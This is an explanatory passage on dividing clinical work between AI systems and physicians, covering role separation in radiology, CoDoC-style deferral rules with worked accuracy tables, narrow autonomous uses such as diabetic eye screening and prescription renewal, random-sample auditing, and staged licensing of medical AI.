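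In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji points out that most of the studies measure steps in care, such as choosing a test or following a guideline. Decades of work on hospital quality have shown that doing better on these measures doesn't always help patients. His example is the Kenyan trial, in which AI Consult improved the notes without clearly reducing treatment failure.

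Ranji's objection is strong, but it doesn't support keeping the doctor as checker, because the Kenyan trial didn't test the AI's advice without a clinician. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to compare the health of patients treated by physicians alone, by AI alone and by both together.

Whyte also argues that medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. Robert Wachter, a physician who agrees with much of the essay, makes a similar point by comparing doctors to doormen. People expected automatic doors to replace doormen, but doormen also take in parcels and listen to residents' complaints, and luxury buildings still employ them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that, unlike keeping a doorman, keeping a doctor in the loop may cause deaths.

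Both sides could be right. A doctor can explain a frightening diagnosis, or help a patient decide whether to accept treatment, without having the power to change the diagnosis. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, want people to stay accountable for treatment decisions no matter how accurate AI becomes, including for weighing each patient's circumstances. The doctor would then still interpret the AI's conclusions for patients, even if she no longer checked them.

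### Giving each party its own tasks

Pranav Rajpurkar, whose study of 227 radiologists appeared earlier, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that AI and radiologists should stop doing the same job side by side. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three versions of their proposal, which they call role separation:

1. The AI goes first. It gathers the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
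2. The radiologist goes first. She reads the image, and the AI then writes the report and suggests follow-up.
3. The department divides up the cases. The AI handles some alone, the radiologist handles others alone, and they share the rest.

A hospital could change the arrangement over the course of a day. For example, the AI might read chest X-rays first overnight, and the doctor might read them first when she is teaching trainees.

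In the first two versions, the AI and the radiologist don't give competing opinions about the same spot on an image. The radiologist doesn't see an AI diagnosis before making her own, so she can't be misled by a wrong one or override a right one. But mistakes can still pass from one to the other. If the AI's summary leaves out the patient's cancer from ten years ago, the radiologist may dismiss a new spot she would otherwise have taken seriously. Someone still has to measure how often the summaries omit such things.

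Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to test these arrangements in pilot programmes and publish the results. They also propose that independent bodies certify AI systems for particular clinical uses, because the FDA's safety review doesn't cover how a product fits into a hospital's work.

### Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

Dividing up the cases requires a rule for who gets which one. Deferral is a rule that leaves some cases to the AI and passes others to a person. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 old X-rays for which it knows the AI's score, the radiologist's answer and the truth:

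| AI's score | X-rays | AI right | Radiologist right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (probably healthy) | 700 | 99% | 96% | AI |
| Middle | 200 | 75% | 90% | Radiologist |
| High (probably diseased) | 100 | 95% | 90% | AI |

Of 1,000 X-rays, the AI alone gets 938 right and the radiologist alone gets 942. If the radiologist decides only the middle group, together they get 968 right, and she reads only 200 X-rays. She never sees the other two groups, so she can't overturn the AI's right answers there or catch its 12 errors.

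CoDoC, an early medical example from Google, works much like this. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how it learns when to defer to clinicians. It needs past cases, each with the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and a test result such as a biopsy, from which it estimates whether the AI or the clinicians did better at each score. The hospital chooses how much to value sensitivity relative to specificity, and CoDoC defers to the clinicians wherever they have the advantage. They then read the image without the AI's help.

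The diagnostic AI doesn't change, so a hospital can add CoDoC to a product it has bought. CoDoC is difficult to train because disease is rare. One hospital's data contained only 26 cancers, and with so few, the boundaries between the groups depend heavily on chance. CoDoC therefore smooths the data, so that cases with nearby scores contribute to each estimate. With little data, this worked better than simply searching for the best thresholds, and with plenty of data it worked about as well.

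The researchers tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 British women. They included cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later, so the sensitivities are lower than in MASAI.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the radiologists | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

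With CoDoC, radiologists would have done a third of the reading and found about as many cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms, but the specificities in the table imply a drop of about 20%.

CoDoC also adapted to a new screening centre. One mammography AI did noticeably worse at an American centre whose cases it had not trained on. After CoDoC learned from that centre's cases, the combined system beat both the AI and the radiologists there, with 55% fewer readings.

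### Where deferral can't help

Dvijotham and colleagues also applied CoDoC to five commercial programs that look for signs of tuberculosis, using chest X-rays from Bangladesh. It raised the specificity of three of them by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points at about the same sensitivity, but didn't improve the two most accurate ones. The researchers then fitted a more flexible version of the rule to the test cases themselves, which gave it an unfair advantage, and it still hardly helped. These two programs' scores were almost no use for predicting when a radiologist would do better.

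The JAMA essay predicts that this situation will become common. People may still have something to add, though, because the rule used only the AI's score. A radiologist might do better on cases identified by something other than that score, such as patients who have had lung surgery.

All of the results for CoDoC come from past cases, and no patient's care depended on CoDoC. The radiologists in the British data had read every mammogram. If they saw only those for which the AI's result was uncertain, cancers would be more common among those mammograms, and radiologists read differently when they expect many cancers. A trial could show whether CoDoC's estimates of their accuracy still held.

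Later work has the same limit. A Dutch team led by Verboom let an AI decide alone only when it was confident, and left the other mammograms to two radiologists. The test used 41,469 stored mammograms from 15,522 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* reports that recall and cancer detection matched those of two radiologists, with 38% less work. Verboom expects that some women will eventually get a result without a radiologist seeing their images, but said in RSNA's *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation* that "we're not there yet".

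Newer deferral methods also count the cost of the person's time. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes a rule that minimises the combined cost of errors and of asking an expert. If an error costs €500 and a radiologist's reading costs €10, the case should go to her only if she is at least 2 percentage points less likely to be wrong than the AI. The paper also proposes giving her some guidance from the AI. That could help her, but it could also bring back the automation bias that CoDoC avoids by having radiologists read unaided.

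A deferral rule can also overload staff. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the AI's confidence is low on every image it produces, the AI will send every image to staff. Waymo's cars overloaded staff in a similar way during the power cut.

### AI that works alone on a narrow task

When AI works autonomously, the doctor's work moves to before and after the decision. She decides in advance which patients the AI may handle and what it may do, and later checks how it did. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* describes this as a change from controlling the AI in real time to authorising it in advance and supervising it afterwards.

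Screening for diabetic eye disease is the best-established case. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, before the patient notices any change. In 2018, the FDA authorised the first program that screens for this damage without a clinician reading the images, and it has since authorised others. Staff at a family practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the program's result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a repeat screening in a year.

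The task suits an autonomous system because it covers one disease and a mistake is often recoverable. A false alarm leads to an appointment with a specialist. If the program misses the disease, the next screening may still catch it in time, since the damage usually develops slowly. But a patient who takes a clear result to mean healthy eyes could ignore symptoms of an eye disease the program doesn't check for.

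Normal chest X-rays are harder, because "normal" means free of every disease the image could show. To handle this, a developer can have the AI clear only the X-rays it rates most likely to be normal and leave the rest to radiologists. The program ChestLink has been certified in Europe since 2022 to report normal chest X-rays by itself. This use is far from standard, and radiologists still report on every image in the English and Singaporean services described earlier.

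Utah has gone further by letting AI renew prescriptions. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that a new state law allows AI to prescribe some drugs. Axios wrote in August 2026 that autonomous care was poised to grow quickly there with little regulation. No published results yet show whether patients do as well as when a doctor renews the prescription.

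Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than writing a new one, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and the patient has already taken the drug. The AI mainly has to detect reasons to stop, such as failing kidneys or a new drug that interacts with the old one. It can't do this if nobody has recorded the change. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a survey of about 2,700 physicians, 55% said extending a current treatment would be a suitable first use for AI prescribing. But 66% said they valued their own autonomy more than an AI's effectiveness.

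Limits can also apply to what the AI does with each patient. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, according to the Hindustan Times article. A clinician sets the target and limits beforehand, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. A 2023 randomised trial described by Medical Economics provides some evidence for this kind of automation. Patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

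Removing people doesn't always save money. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* compared two radiologists, an AI with a radiologist to settle doubtful cases, and an AI alone. In its model, AI alone might find more cancers but cost more, partly because of costs after screening. The AI with a radiologist offered the best balance of cost and benefit.

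### Checking a sample

An organisation that lets an AI act alone can still review some of its outputs afterwards. Suppose reviewers check 300 outputs chosen at random and find no errors. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of 300 right answers in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. So the reviewers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. More generally, the upper limit after a sample without errors is about 3 divided by the number of outputs reviewed:

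| Outputs reviewed, with no errors found | Error rate probably below |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Sampling is an efficient way to find common errors. The insurance company in the earlier example needed 500 hours to check all of a day's claims. At three minutes each, it could check a sample of 300 in 15 hours. Its AI was wrong on 2% of claims, so the sample would contain about six errors.

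The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that the true error rate is below about 2%. Reviewers should therefore give their own answer before they see the AI's, or use evidence that the AI didn't have. The sample must also be random. If staff review only the cases that patients complained about, they will miss errors that patients don't notice.

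The AI can have a low average error rate and still do badly for one group of patients. If 5% of patients are pregnant, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Even if the AI is right about all 15, its error rate for pregnant patients could be as high as 18%, so the hospital would have to sample them separately.

Checking a sample of outputs is unlikely to reveal rare disasters. Suppose an AI handles a million prescription renewals a year and makes a fatal mistake in one of every 100,000. About ten patients a year would die, but reviewers who check 300 renewals a month would have only about a 4% chance of seeing even one of these mistakes in a year. Testing the AI on deliberately dangerous cases is more likely to reveal the problem, and a fixed limit on the dose can prevent some of the deaths even if nobody foresaw the particular mistake.

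Hospitals may not be doing even simple follow-up. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch. Some hospitals may have had such arrangements and not written about them, and 12 studies are too few to describe hospitals in general. Follow-up matters because an AI can get worse without anyone changing it, as patients, equipment and treatments change. The review proposes a six-point checklist that covers governance from design to maintenance after launch.

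### Licensing the AI like a doctor

Another proposal is to license autonomous AI in stages, as states license doctors. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) raised the idea while Congress was considering a bill that would let AI prescribe drugs without a human signature. Alon Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel developed a version in JAMA in April 2026, so the two sides of the later dispute about doormen had already agreed on how to regulate autonomous AI.

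Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI, using the example of an AI at a rural clinic that has lost its doctors:

1. The AI takes the American medical licensing exams, plus any relevant specialist exams, and has to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It works at the clinic under supervision, like a newly qualified doctor, while clinicians review a set number of its cases.
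3. It receives a licence for a limited range of work. For example, it might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. It passes serious cases, and any outside its range, to a person.
4. The licence expires after a year or two, and monitoring continues throughout.

A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would issue the licences. The hospital or clinic would also be responsible for testing the AI on its own patients.

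The exam is the weakest part of the plan, because an AI can pass it without the years with patients that a human candidate has had. The supervised period is much more informative, because it tests the AI where it will work. How informative it is depends on the number of cases and on how well the supervisors check them. If they approve what the AI says without checking, the licence will rest on the same poor checking it was supposed to replace.

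Some groups would rather have states do the licensing. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, separates AI that informs from AI that acts alone, and preventive care from critical care. It also states that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human practitioners. Bergman advises states not to certify clinical competence themselves and wants one national standard, with state rules on matters such as supervision. A national standard would spare developers from meeting many different ones, but any mistake in it would affect the whole country.

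Licensing an AI doesn't settle who pays for its work or its mistakes. As epocrates notes in its summary of the August essay, American health insurance has no payment category for care without a clinician, and liability rules are written for care that a person supervises. Regulators could withdraw the AI's licence after a mistake, but any compensation for the patient would have to come from a company or a hospital.

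Licensing software also raises a problem that licensing doctors doesn't, because a company can replace the model overnight and the new version may fail at something the old one did well. Waymo's August 2025 update, for instance, led some cars that had stopped for a school bus to drive on. A licence based on last year's supervised cases would be weak evidence of how well the new version works, so regulators would have to decide which changes require a new period of supervision.
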